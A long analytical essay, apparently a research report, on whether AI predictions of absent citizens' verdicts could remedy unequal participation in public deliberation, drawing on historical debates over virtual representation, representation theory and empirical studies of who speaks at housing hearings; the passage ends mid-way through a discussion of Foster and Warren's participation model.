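# Unequal participation in public deliberation, and whose voice an AI prediction of the public's verdict would carry

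## The objection, the proposed remedy and the terms they need

In public deliberation, members of a public exchange information and reasons about a shared question before they, or officials who answer to them, decide it. This happens in town meetings, public hearings, consultations and citizens' assemblies, and more loosely in the weeks before an election. This report calls any such procedure a *real process*, meaning that actual people take part in it and reach a collective decision. Critics have long complained that some groups turn up, get heard and win far more often than others. A newer proposal for dealing with this is to use large language models (AI systems that learn from huge collections of human writing) to estimate what everybody would say, including people who never take part.

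The suggestion matters most for questions that no public has yet judged. Suppose an advanced AI system produced a treatment that added fifty healthy years to most lives. Somebody would have to decide whether clinics may offer it, public insurers must pay for it, or the law should forbid it. Trials could measure the extra years and the side effects, but they could not settle how to weigh those years against slower turnover in jobs, housing and political office, or how to treat people who think a life should end at about its present length. A person's *verdict* is their judgement on whether an option like this should be allowed, required or refused. An *aggregation rule*, such as majority vote, combines many such judgements into a public's verdict.

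### The argument, step by step

The case for leaving the verdict to people goes like this:

1. Whether to allow, require or refuse the treatment is partly a question of value, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it.
2. Everyone who would live with the result has *standing*, which means that their verdict counts in the decision.
3. Neither an AI system nor the company that built it has the standing to settle the question on everyone else's behalf.
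4. So the verdict should come from the people with standing, through their own real processes.

The objection from unequal participation accepts the first three steps and attacks the fourth:

5. Real processes have *participation gaps*: a group's share of those who take part differs from its share of the population.
6. Organised, wealthy and majority groups therefore get more influence than their numbers warrant. Minorities and disabled people get less, and future generations get none.
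7. So the verdict of a real process is not the verdict of the people with standing.

The remedy then follows:

8. A good enough AI could produce a *predicted verdict* for each person with standing, that is, an estimate of the verdict the person would give, made without asking them.
9. An aggregation rule could count all those estimates equally, whoever did or did not turn up.
10. So where the two differ, the predicted verdict of everyone has a better claim to be the people's verdict than the result of the real process.

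Steps 5 and 6 are empirical and need support from records of who takes part. The inference from step 7 to step 10 is weaker. Step 7 describes a fault in existing processes, which could be addressed by inviting people at random, paying for their time, making the building accessible, or appointing a *proxy* (such as a guardian or a commissioner for future generations) for those who cannot speak there. To reach step 10, a defender of prediction has to show that it would do better than the best real process a society could manage, not just better than a badly attended hearing. Step 4 is also ambiguous, because someone may want the outcome to match what people think, or may want people to make the decision themselves. An accurate prediction could satisfy the first demand but not the second.

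*A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) gives the fullest plan for such a predictor. Leike wrote it while working on AI alignment at OpenAI. His model is the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and decide. He estimates that a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could put millions of small value questions to mini-publics. He would instead record people of varied backgrounds deliberating with AI help, and have each of them write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. A language model would learn to imitate each participant given that text. Many copies of the model, each given a different background, would then debate a new question, and an aggregation rule would turn the result into an answer within hours or minutes.

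Leike rates the plan very high on inclusion because the model could represent the outlook of subgroups that have no members. This is a strange strength, since nobody exists who could say that the model had got them wrong. He also notes that the people whose discussions train the model would affect the results far more than anyone else, and that the public would not actually take part, which he counts as a large weakness in the plan's legitimacy. He says that people should always be involved in important decisions, and offers the simulation as an inexpensive approximation for the rest. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* likewise proposes that simulations support human judgement rather than replace it. Step 10 goes further than either Leike or that paper.

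Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, offers a more philosophical basis for a similar hope. John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion. Neuman suggests that a language model might approach impartiality differently, because it has no social position of its own and has absorbed descriptions of a great many. He calls the result a "view from everywhere". He presents this as a hypothesis alongside less flattering ones, including that the model merely averages the opinions in its training text or repeats the outlook of the institutions that produce most of that text.

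Even if the hopeful hypothesis were true, it would not establish step 8. Neuman asks about the moral judgement a model gives by default, when nobody has told it whose views to represent. A predicted verdict is an estimate of what particular people would conclude, and a fair-minded judge can easily reach a conclusion that most of them reject. Neuman points out that a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy without making it just, and an accurate prediction of that population's verdict would be that it supports the policy.

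### Current opinion, informed opinion and process outcome

"The verdict a person would give" could mean several things, and a builder has to pick one before training anything.

*Current opinion* is what people would answer if a pollster asked them today. Predicting it has the advantage that researchers can check the prediction with an ordinary survey. But most people have never thought about a treatment that adds fifty years of life, so many would improvise their answers, and might answer differently if the question were worded differently. Neuman adds that preferences can rest on misinformation, or on people having adapted to oppressive conditions. Even a perfect prediction of current opinion would reproduce all of these problems.

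*Informed opinion* is what people would think after receiving balanced information and discussing the question properly. This is Leike's target, and the measure he cares about most is whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one. A deliberative poll offers another check, because it surveys people before and after they learn about the question and discuss it. South Korea held one in 2017 on two nuclear reactors.

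Whoever sets the target decides how much improvement counts as "informed". An extreme case is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, quoted in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which is what an idealised version of us would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Leike presents his plan as a first practical step towards that idea, but he wants it to represent people's current values, with new recordings as those values change. He also sees that going further is difficult because education tends to change what people value. A simulated citizen with much better judgement may therefore no longer resemble the real one. The more a builder idealises the citizen, the less anyone can check the prediction, because no actual person will ever be in the condition it describes.

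*Process outcome* is what the real process would decide, such as how the referendum would go or what the ministry would do after its consultation. An investor in life extension would pay for a forecast of it, and everyone could check the forecast by waiting, but it is useless as a remedy for exclusion. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but 10% of those who vote on the treatment, and 80% of the group would refuse it, compared with 40% of everyone else. Across the whole population, 52% would refuse the treatment. If the voters think like the rest of their groups, only 44% of them would refuse it, so it would be approved. A perfect predictor of the process outcome would therefore predict approval, and any improvement in a predictor's accuracy would make it reflect the unequal turnout more closely.

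The targets are also hard to separate in practice. A builder who aims at informed opinion needs real deliberations to train on and to score against, and those have participation gaps of their own. Leike expects the people he records to differ from the people the technology affects, so he wants their backgrounds documented to let the simulation correct for the difference. Without some such correction, a model would learn the informed opinion of the sort of person who agrees to spend a weekend deliberating. Leike also says the biggest risk in adding up the simulated preferences is that the result would mirror existing power structures.

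### Mediators, representatives and simulators

People use AI in public deliberation in at least three different roles, and arguments about one often get applied to another.

An *AI mediator* summarises or reconciles what real participants have said. The best-known one is the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might all accept and revises them in response to members' reactions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* asks whether such a system could ease a tension described by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which mass participation, serious deliberation and political equality tend to undermine one another. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) looks at automated deliberation as a way to bring some of the benefits of small assemblies to the wider society. A mediator may make it easier to take part and make the discussion fairer for those who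 do, but in both cases it has no views to work with from people who stay away.

A related tool supplies arguments instead of opinions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) observes that participants in online political discussions are self-selected, and that neither recruitment nor human moderators can fully make up for this. Its bot looks for arguments that nobody in the discussion has raised and adds one. The bot does not estimate how many people hold the argument or who they are, so it can't misrepresent anyone's verdict.

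An *AI representative* speaks for one identifiable person, who can inspect and correct what it says. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that works this way. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It can then join deliberations while the user is away, write an opinion on the user's behalf and rank candidate statements for the group's position. The user can edit or withdraw any of this, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them. The paper builds on work by Jarrett and colleagues, whose standard for such an agent is that the group should reach the same outcome as it would have if the person had taken part. Such agents could greatly help people who lack time, but they do less for people who never sign up, and they cannot interview people who have not yet been born.

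The last role is the simulator. A *simulated respondent* is a language model told to answer as a person with given traits, where no real person checks the answer. Low and colleagues note that the people a simulation depicts cannot see, sanction or correct it. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used simulated stakeholders only to raise missing points of view in a student assembly, whose human members still did the deliberating. The remedy in steps 8 to 10 relies on them much more heavily, because the simulated answers are the verdict. It also can't use the safer roles instead, because only a simulator reaches everyone who is absent. A simulator can do this because it needs nothing from them, including their agreement that it represents them correctly.

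*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) criticizes the assumption, shared by representatives and simulators, that a language model reasons roughly as the citizen would. With a representative, the citizen can at least notice when the model reasons differently.

### Weight error and content error

Real public deliberation and AI prediction tend to go wrong in different ways. A *weight error* occurs when a group's verdict counts for more or less in the collective result than it should. A *content error* occurs when the procedure attributes to a group a verdict that its members do not hold. The objection to real processes is mainly about weight errors, since people who come to a hearing can say what they think, but some groups are overrepresented and others underrepresented. Prediction raises a worry mainly about content errors, because a model can give every group its exact share and still misstate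 its members' opinions. One form of content error is *flattening*, where a model makes the members of a group more alike than they are, so that a divided minority appears united.

Both procedures can misreport people's views or give them the wrong weight. An association that claims to speak for disabled people at a hearing may misreport their views, and a predictor with a poorly chosen aggregation rule will give everyone's views the wrong weight. The right weight also depends on how much standing each person has. Equal weight for each person is the usual starting point, though someone could argue that people with more at stake in the treatment should count for more.

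Still, the errors differ in how easy they are to find. Comparing an attendance list with a census can show that a group is missing, even if nobody knows what its members think. If some members did take part, and they resemble the rest, a statistician can give their answers more weight. Finding a content error requires asking people, which prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. Content errors will therefore probably be hardest to catch in the groups with the largest participation gaps, because there is the least data on those groups to check the prediction against.

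Content error can also bring back the exclusion that prediction was meant to cure. A predictor with little information about a minority might assign its members roughly the majority's opinion of life extension and then count every person equally. The published breakdown would show every group in its correct proportion, but the minority's actual view would have had no effect on the result. The survey tests are needed to establish how large a content error must be before it is worse than the weight error it replaces.

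### Why present failures do not settle it

Current models do badly at this. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated Koreans' answers differed from the real survey answers of their demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. That is a strong reason not to let such a simulation decide anything today, but a much weaker reason to reject step 8, which concerns a good enough AI. The six models tested had their reasoning modes switched off and worked from short invented profiles. A later system that knew a person's actual writings and past choices might come far closer. Anyone who objects only to inaccuracy should drop the objection once the predictions are accurate. Many critics would not, which suggests that they also object to something else.

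Better models will not necessarily remove every error. Some content error comes from a shortage of information about people who leave few written traces, and a more capable model with the same records may produce guesses that are more fluent but no more accurate. There may also be nothing definite to predict. A person who has never considered living to 140 might reach either verdict, depending on whom they talked to first and which worry came up early. Even an ideal predictor could give only a spread of possible verdicts for that person, and somebody would still have to decide how to turn the spread into a vote.

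## Arguments about speaking for people who are absent

People in power were deciding for others without asking them long before anyone proposed doing it with a language model. They usually claimed that voters shared, or at least understood, the interests of people without a vote. Some critics replied that this claim was false, but others raised objections that would hold even if it were true, and more accurate prediction cannot answer those objections.

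### Virtual representation

In 1765 the British Parliament put a stamp duty on legal papers, newspapers and other printed matter in the American colonies, which elected none of its members. Thomas Whately, a Treasury official who helped to draft the law, had a defence ready in *The Regulations Lately Made*. He accepted that Parliament could tax British subjects only with the consent of their representatives. His argument that the colonists did have representatives goes roughly like this:

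1. Nine tenths of the people of Britain have no vote, including women, leaseholders and the inhabitants of Birmingham and Manchester.
2. Parliament represents them all the same, because each member has a duty to the whole country, not just to the borough that chose him.
3. The colonists are in the same position.
4. So Parliament represents the colonists too, and a majority of its members can consent to a tax for them.

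Whately's phrase was that "none are actually, all are virtually represented", and the doctrine goes by the name of virtual representation.

An accurate prediction of what the colonists wanted would help only a little with step 2, because it would inform a dutiful member of their wishes but wouldn't make a careless one consider them. It would not help with step 3, which is the weakest. A member who taxed Birmingham usually taxed his own voters as well, whereas a tax on America spared them. Whately comes close to admitting this when he writes that people in Britain would "justly and loudly complain" if they alone had to keep paying.

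Prediction would still have improved on virtual representation, because it could have shown that the colonists refused the tax. On Whately's account, a majority in Parliament consented for them whatever they thought. But the colonists were heavily outnumbered, so an aggregation rule that counted everyone in Britain and America equally might still have produced a verdict in favor of the tax. No predictor could settle whether the colonists belonged in that count or were a separate people entitled to their own verdict, because that is a question about standing.

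In *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe* (1792), Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, defined virtual representation as "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between those who act and those in whose name they act. He thought it often worked better than election, since people may choose the wrong man but common interests and feelings rarely mislead. But he thought it could not last without "a substratum in the actual", meaning that the member must have some real relation to the people he speaks for. Irish law had barred Catholics from voting since 1728, though by his estimate they were at least two thirds of the population. A politician gets to know Catholics when they keep asking him for favours, but Burke was sure that thousands of people in Ireland had never talked with a Catholic, except perhaps to a gardener's workman or to ask the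 way.

A predictor could meet the part of Burke's condition that concerns knowledge if it kept learning from actual members of the group. A model of Irish Catholic opinion that had learned mostly from what Protestants wrote about Catholics would not meet it. The rest of the condition concerns power. Burke complained that candidates "neither loved, nor respected, nor feared" the Catholics, and that some landlords refused to let land to them because tenants without votes were no use at elections. A Catholic with a vote could have withheld it from a candidate who treated him badly, but nobody can withhold a predicted verdict, because whoever runs the predictor already has it.

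Burke's idea also differs from prediction because it represents interests rather than verdicts. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin observes in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that Burke treats interests as objective and unattached to particular people. On that view, a wise member of Parliament could know what was good for Irish Catholics without asking any of them. A verdict belongs to a particular person, who may be unwise, so an AI system built to Burke's plan could override the verdicts that a predictor tries to estimate. Parvu's *The Avatars of Virtual Representation* (2010) adds that Burke's "interests" and "descriptions" of people have no obvious modern equivalents, which is also a problem for anyone who has to sort a population into groups before simulating it.

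American courts have had to decide whether similar interests are enough to bind an absent person. Johnson's *Due or Voodoo Process* describes a doctrine, also called virtual representation, that let a court hold someone to the result of a lawsuit they had taken no part in if a party to it had similar interests. Johnson objects that a lawsuit counts as property, and that the US Constitution does not let a court take property without notice and a chance of meaningful participation. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) the Supreme Court largely agreed. An aircraft enthusiast had sued for some government records and lost, and his friend then sued for the same records. The Court refused to bind the friend just because the two men wanted the same thing. It kept some exceptions, including suits brought by guardians and trustees, where a legal relationship justifies binding the absent person.

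### James Mill, and the reply by Thompson and Wheeler

In his essay on government (1820), James Mill took a gloomier view of politicians than Whately had. He held that people with power over others use it for their own benefit, so government is safe only if the voters share the interests of the whole community. He then looked for people who could be denied the vote without upsetting this match of interests, and concluded that those whose interests are plainly included in other people's "may be struck off without inconvenience" (reprinted by Liberty Fund). He counted children and women among them, women because he thought the interests of almost all of them were included in those of their fathers or husbands.

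William Thompson answered that paragraph with a whole book, *Appeal of One Half the Human Race, Women* (1825). In the opening letter, he credits most of the ideas to Anna Wheeler, an Irish socialist like himself. He says she wrote a few of the pages alone, and he calls the rest their joint property, with himself as her "interpreter". He had wanted her to publish under her own name. He also admits that, as a man, he could follow the argument but did not feel the injury as she did. So a man wrote down much of this attack on men representing women, but he did so on behalf of a woman he knew, who could correct him.

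Thompson and Wheeler begin with the word "almost" in Mill's argument. By their estimate, between a sixth and a quarter of all adults were women with neither a husband nor a father to represent them, and Mill's own reasoning entitled those women to vote. They imagine Mill caught with a dozen smugglers. The judge reasons that almost all of the thirteen are guilty, so he sentences all thirteen to transportation. Someone could easily make the same mistake with a model that is right about most members of a group, by assuming it is right about all of them.

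They then deny that the interests coincide even for wives and daughters. Husbands had great legal power over their wives, and Mill's first premise was that people use power over others for their own benefit. If men do not use their power over women this way, the premise is not a law of human nature, and Mill loses his argument for giving men the vote. Thompson compares the idea of "involving" interests to "the exploded sophistry of 'virtual representation.'"

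In their last argument, they assume for the sake of discussion that Mill had his facts right. If two groups had identical interests, that would be no more reason to exclude women than to exclude men. People want political rights for two reasons. Votes protect their property and persons, which someone else's vote might conceivably do for them. Using political rights also exercises people's minds and widens their sympathies beyond the household, and nobody can do that on another's behalf. *Feminist Political Theory without Apology* (2020) credits the *Appeal* with undermining the credibility of Mill's liberal utilitarianism. The *Appeal* was written by utilitarians, though, and this argument is based on the good that taking part does people.

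An accurate prediction of each person's verdict would meet the complaint about "almost", since it would reflect that a widow has no husband to speak for her. It would also pick up a wife's disagreement with her husband, which Mill's scheme ignored, but it would not help develop her mind. How much that counts against prediction depends on what prediction replaces. Someone who never votes or attends hearings gets no such benefit now, so she loses nothing to a predictor unless it makes others less willing to involve her. Someone who would have taken part, but stays at home because the predictor will supply her verdict, does lose that benefit.

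### Authorisation, accountability, resemblance and acting for someone

Pitkin's own account helps to explain why people can agree that a prediction is accurate and still disagree about whether it represents anyone. Her basic definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, is that to represent is to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the different views of representation that she found in ordinary use, four of which bear on a predictor. (She discusses symbols too. A flag stands for a country because people accept it, and accuracy has nothing to do with it.)

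*Authorisation* means that people give a representative the right to act for them before the representative does so, as voters do in an election or a client does by signing a power of attorney. Someone who was never asked has not authorised a prediction of their verdict. A public could instead authorise the method, perhaps by a referendum on whether to use a predictor for questions like the life-extension treatment. But the people the predictor was meant to include would be the most likely to miss that referendum. This circularity is awkward but not unique to AI, since nobody now alive voted for most of the constitutions in force.

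*Accountability* means that the representative must afterwards answer to the represented, who can dismiss or punish one who served them badly. People can't vote out a prediction, so whoever built or ran the predictor would have to answer for it. The developer or operator could show each person the verdict attributed to them and let them dispute it. That would help, but it requires the person to pay attention and reply, and it turns the predictor into something close to an AI representative. Accountability would be needed even if the predictions were accurate, because a person might agree that the forecast was right about her last month but say that she has since changed her mind.

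Prediction does best if representation means *resemblance*, where a body represents the people by being like them. John Adams wanted the American legislature to be an exact portrait of the people in miniature, and a model of every citizen could be a better portrait than any parliament. Pitkin worries that a portrait gives information but does not act, and that nobody can hold a person to account for what they are like. Whoever builds the model must also choose which likenesses matter. A simulation could match the population on age, sex and income but miss chronic illness, which would probably matter more to a verdict on fifty added years of life.

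Pitkin favoured *acting for* someone. *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, gives the definition as acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to their wishes. It adds that the representative should be neither an independent expert nor a mere commissioner. A predictor of current opinion is close to being a commissioner, since it passes on whatever people would say. The more its builder idealises people's opinions, the closer it gets to the expert. A good representative can also notice that people would accept the treatment if the law raised the pension age more slowly, and bargain for that, which a list of verdicts cannot do. Simulated citizens could bargain too, but accuracy about the original question would not guarantee that real citizens would accept the new options and compromises they produced.

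Pitkin also insisted that the people represented must be capable of acting and judging for themselves. A representative who keeps acting against their wishes owes them an explanation. A person depicted by a simulated respondent may not know that there is anything to explain.

### Why presence might matter

Anne Phillips and Jane Mansbridge wrote about who sits in parliaments, and neither thought that women or minorities all want the same thing. In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), Phillips contrasts a politics of ideas, in which it doesn't matter who puts forward a view as long as someone does, with a politics in which it also matters who is in the room. An AI prediction takes the politics of ideas about as far as it can go, because it can put forward people's views without any of them being present. Phillips objects that excluded people have had little chance to work out what they want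 or get it onto the agenda, so a list of existing ideas will leave out some that they would have developed. She does not promise that presence will fix this. She calls electing more women a shot in the dark, though she thinks it more likely to succeed than leaving the job to men.

Mansbridge gives a "contingent yes" to the question in the title of her article *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). She thinks that having representatives from one's own group has disadvantages, including the suggestion that members of the group share some essential nature. In her view, it is most worthwhile despite these disadvantages where the group's interests are not yet "crystallised", where mistrust impairs communication with outsiders, where a history of subordination has made people doubt that the group can rule, or where the group regards the government as illegitimate.

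One of her examples is a 1993 US Senate vote on an amendment to renew a design patent for an emblem that included the Confederate flag. It was hardly an issue anyone had campaigned on, and a pollster asking Black Americans about design patents the week before would have learned very little. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, saw what the amendment meant, objected on the floor and persuaded the Senate to reverse an earlier vote.

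A capable language model might well have spotted the flag. Models are good at listing objections, and one could check every bill before Congress, which a single senator cannot do. This weakens the argument from unformed interests, at least the part about noticing issues. A model's ability to spot an issue is less useful for predicting what a group would conclude about it, since the group's members may have no settled verdict until they have talked to one another.

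Mistrust can also cause content error, because people who distrust an interviewer leave things out or say what seems safe, and a model that learns from their answers will learn the safe version. Some might confide in a machine more readily than in an official, so using a machine could make their answers more or less candid. Even a builder who avoided this error would still have to convince the group, and a good score on the builder's own test may not convince people who already suspect the builder. Accuracy also doesn't address Mansbridge's concern about a group's apparent ability to rule, since a correct estimate of Black opinion doesn't show people that Black people can govern, as a parliament with Black members does.

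Iris Marion Young, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), distinguishes a group's *social perspective* from its interests and opinions. A perspective is the experience and questions that people start from because of their position in society. Her example is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a Black newspaper whose writers disagreed on many issues but wrote about events that mattered to Black readers, with those readers' experience in mind. A predicted verdict records only a person's conclusion, so two people with very different perspectives can produce the same entry, "refuse". One might refuse the life-extension treatment on religious grounds, and the other because she expects to spend the extra years caring for relatives. A decent pension and care policy might change her mind but not his. Even a tally of perfectly predicted verdicts would omit these reasons, though a simulated debate might preserve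 some of them.

Young's account supports the critics of prediction on only some points. She argues that a representative cannot be identical to the people represented and does not need to be. She sees representation as a relationship over time, in which constituents authorise someone and later call them to account. The difference between a model and a person is therefore not in itself an objection. She would object that the model and the person have no further relationship after the estimate is made.

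### Speaking for others, and being heard

Linda Alcoff's essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) starts with the case of Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books made it harder for their own work to get a hearing. She agreed. Their objection did not depend on her accounts being inaccurate. An official prediction of the public's verdict could crowd people out in the same way. A member of a minority who disagreed with it would have to argue against a published figure, which might well be correct, for what her own group thinks.

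Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether listeners believe them, and that privileged people who speak for oppressed people often reinforce the oppression. But she rejects the conclusion that everyone should speak only for themselves, because a person who stays silent still affects others and may just be avoiding criticism. She asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position bears on what they say, whether they can be held responsible for it, and what effect it is likely to have. All four questions apply to a company that wants to publish the predicted verdict of a people it has never met. Perfect accuracy would help with the last question if it prevented harmful misstatements, but would hardly help with the others.

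In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders criticises deliberation as it actually happens. She argues that it favours people who speak in a calm, reasoned and general way, and that listeners give more credit to high-status speakers even when others offer equally good reasons. Much of her evidence comes from studies of juries and other small groups. Inviting everyone to take part would not solve the problem if participants still listened mainly to the usual people. This helps the case for a predictor, which could count the verdict of someone who never got to speak.

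Leike wants a simulated mini-public that always matches the decisions of a real one. If juries defer to confident men with degrees, the simulation has to reproduce that deference. The builder could give every simulated speaker equal time and weight, which might be fairer, but the simulation would no longer predict what the real mini-public would decide.

Sanders proposed testimony instead, in which people tell others about their lives in their own way, without having to argue for a common position. A model can write moving testimony, but a listener who knows that no one lived through the events described has much less reason to change their mind because of it, and if the listener doesn't know, someone has deceived them.

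### The reply on behalf of prediction

A defender of prediction can accept most of this and still argue that a fair test compares a predictor with the guesses people would otherwise make about the views of those who are absent, not with a hearing that everyone attends. The hearing on the life-extension treatment will go ahead without the people who can't come. Someone there will say what "ordinary families" think, and an official will guess at the rest. As Alcoff saw, staying silent leaves whoever speaks next to represent the absent. That person can be a bad proxy, as Burke's member who had never talked to a Catholic was.

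The earlier example supports the reply, because it shows that a fairly poor proxy for a minority can give a more accurate result than a vote in which few of its members take part. The minority made up 30% of the people but cast only 10% of the votes, so the vote understated refusals by 8 points (44% instead of 52%). A predictor that gave both groups their proper weight and was right about the majority could be wrong about the minority by as much as 26 points and still come closer to the true share than the vote did.

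There is much less room for error in getting the decision right. If the predictor puts the minority's refusals below about 73% instead of 80%, the treatment wins approval, as it did in the real vote. An error of 29 points, the average that Jang and colleagues found for simulated Koreans, would make the prediction less accurate than the vote. Errors of the same size about the majority would shift the prediction even more, because the majority has more than twice the weight.

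This is a good argument for predicting what absent people would say and showing the predictions to those who decide. If the predicted verdict of the whole population differs sharply from the result of a hearing, officials have a reason to delay the decision and find the people who were missing. It is a weaker argument for letting the predicted verdict replace the result, because officials could ask most living adults directly, at some expense. The argument is strongest where asking is impossible, as with people not yet born, but in those cases nobody can check whether the prediction is accurate.

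An inexpensive proxy can also reduce the pressure to ask people themselves. When American colonists objected to a tax that their own representatives had not approved, Thomas Whately told them that Parliament already represented them. James Mill gave much the same reason for denying women the vote. A legislature with an excellent predictor of the public's verdict would have a stronger version of that excuse, and might find it harder to justify paying for the interpreters, childcare and evening meetings that help people take part.

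## Records of who takes part and whose wishes become policy

The objection to real processes is that some groups take part far more than others and get more of what they want as a result. American researchers have tested both claims by comparing the names of speakers, the text of comments and the answers to old opinion polls with official records. They have documented the participation gaps well, but have found it much harder to show that the gaps decide outcomes. In May 2026, political scientists were still arguing about the best-known result on that question.

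### Why a few large winners organise and many small losers do not

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a government is writing rules for the life-extension treatment, and one draft allows only five existing clinic chains to offer it. Each chain would gain $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. Ten million patients would each pay $6 more a year, or $60 million in total. The patients would lose more than the chains would gain, and they far outnumber the chains' owners.

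The chains will probably dominate the hearing anyway. If $100,000 spent on a lawyer raises the draft's chances by five percentage points, a chain can expect to gain $500,000 in the first year alone, so it should hire the lawyer even if the other four do nothing. A patient has $6 a year at stake. Even if she could defeat the draft just by turning up, a babysitter might cost her more than she saved. The patients could easily outspend the chains by giving a dollar each. But they face what economists call the free-rider problem, because each can reason that her own dollar makes no difference and that she will pay the lower price anyway if the others win.

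*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) lists selective incentives, by-products and coercion as exceptions. A union can offer insurance only to members, a club that exists for some other purpose can also lobby, and a law can make people pay dues. The political scientist David Truman was more optimistic. He thought officials would look after unorganised people for fear that they would organise if treated badly. On Olson's account that threat is weak, because officials know the patients may never organise.

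Olson's argument is probably the best one for a predictor, which could count the patient's verdict without her having to take part. But it doesn't show that verdicts should count equally. If the patients lost only $2 each, or $20 million in total, most might still reject the draft, even though the chains would gain more than the patients lost.

### Who speaks at housing meetings

New housing fits this pattern. The neighbours of a proposed apartment block get the traffic and construction noise, while the benefit of slightly lower rents is spread across a whole region. Some of the people who would gain most don't yet live in the town. Massachusetts law adds to the imbalance by requiring towns to mail notice of the hearing to owners of adjoining land and to some of those owners' neighbours within 300 feet. Everyone else has to find the notice in a newspaper or at the town hall.

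Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, studied such hearings in 97 cities and towns around Boston between 2015 and 2017. Most towns there record the names and addresses of people who speak. The researchers collected the minutes for projects of more than one home, found 3,123 speakers, and matched 2,580 of them to the state's list of registered voters. They could then compare the speakers with about 1.6 million voters who had not spoken.

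| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Average years registered at the address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections voted in | 50.2% | 27.2% |

Democrats and Republicans spoke at about the same rates. The voter list doesn't record homeownership, so the researchers checked the 85 speakers in the town of Arlington against property deeds. Renters made up 39% of the town but 22% of its speakers. The list also lacks income and race and omits residents who aren't registered to vote, so the true gaps between speakers and residents may well be larger.

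Yoder (2020), in *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?*, linked property deeds in California and Texas to comments at city council meetings, campaign donations and voting records. Becoming an owner made people more likely to speak at meetings and to donate to candidates, so homeowners don't speak more just because the sort of person who buys a house is also the sort who goes to meetings. Olson's theory predicts this effect, because buying a house gives a person a larger stake in what the council does.

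If child care and travel are the main obstacles, letting people speak from home should narrow the gaps. The pandemic provided a rough test. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise for online housing meetings between March and September 2020, matching 798 speakers in 76 of the same towns. Compared with voters in general, speakers were 13 percentage points more likely to be white, 22 points more likely to be over 50, and 25 points more likely to own their homes. These gaps were much like those at in-person meetings, and the researchers conclude that practical barriers are not the main cause.

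That may be too strong, since the pandemic fell hardest on renters, Black and Hispanic residents and families with young children, the people the online format was supposed to help. The online meetings were also new, and just as long as the in-person ones. But the result fits Olson's argument, since a person who expects to gain almost nothing by attending won't come just because it takes an hour instead of an evening. Attempts to make voting easier have had mixed results too. Einstein and her colleagues cite research by Berinsky in the United States and de Kadt in South Africa in which easier voting widened the gaps in turnout, and research by Bonica and colleagues in which all-mail voting in Colorado narrowed them.

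### Why reweighting the speakers does not recover the public's verdict

At the in-person meetings, 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing, 14.6% supported it, and the rest were neutral. Voters in the same towns had seemed much friendlier to housing in 2010, when 56% of them voted to keep Chapter 40B, a state law that lets developers of affordable homes bypass local zoning in towns that have few such homes. If we leave out the neutral comments to match the yes-or-no vote, supporters made 19% of the comments, 37 points less than the share of voters who backed the law.

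The comparison is imperfect because the referendum was about a law, while the hearings were about particular buildings and took place at least five years later. Einstein and colleagues expect people who favour affordable housing in general to oppose a project next door. So some of the people who didn't attend might also have opposed these projects, and nobody can tell from the minutes how much of the gap comes from who attended and how much from the difference in what was being decided.

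Giving more weight to the few speakers from an underrepresented group works only if they resemble the members who stayed away, and here they probably didn't. Neither age nor sex significantly predicted opposition among the speakers, so giving more weight to younger people and women would hardly have changed the overall result. When Einstein and colleagues broke down comments from the online meetings by home ownership, race, sex and party, support never exceeded 21% in any category. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest component, so no weighting by any one of those traits could have raised support above 21%. Most speakers, whatever their group, seem to have come because they objected.

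A model trained on transcripts of these meetings would have the same problem. If its builder told it to answer as a 30-year-old renter, it would rely on what it had learned from the 30-year-old renters who came to complain. Counting young renters in proportion to their share of the population would then give them the right weight but still misrepresent their views. To avoid this, the builder would need to get answers from people who had no particular reason to come, perhaps by inviting them at random or running a survey.

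The minutes also omit projects that nobody proposed. In a passage quoted by CHAPA, a Massachusetts housing organisation, Einstein and her co-authors warn that developers who expect a fight may drop a good project or propose more expensive homes to cover the cost. Counting speakers would not show how often that happens.

### When taking part helps poorer residents

Since hearings attract such an unrepresentative crowd, some reformers would hold fewer of them. Foster and Warren (2025), in *Why participation?*, argue that this could make outcomes more unequal. In their mathematical model, a politician has to place a project that benefits the whole city but burdens the district where it goes. The politician cares more about one district than the other and doesn't know how heavy the burden would be in either. There are three ways to decide:

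- The politician can choose the site alone.
- The politician can hold hearings, which let opponents delay the project. Delay costs the opponents effort, so the amount they cause shows how much they mind.
- Each district can accept or refuse the project itself, in return for a payment from the developer.

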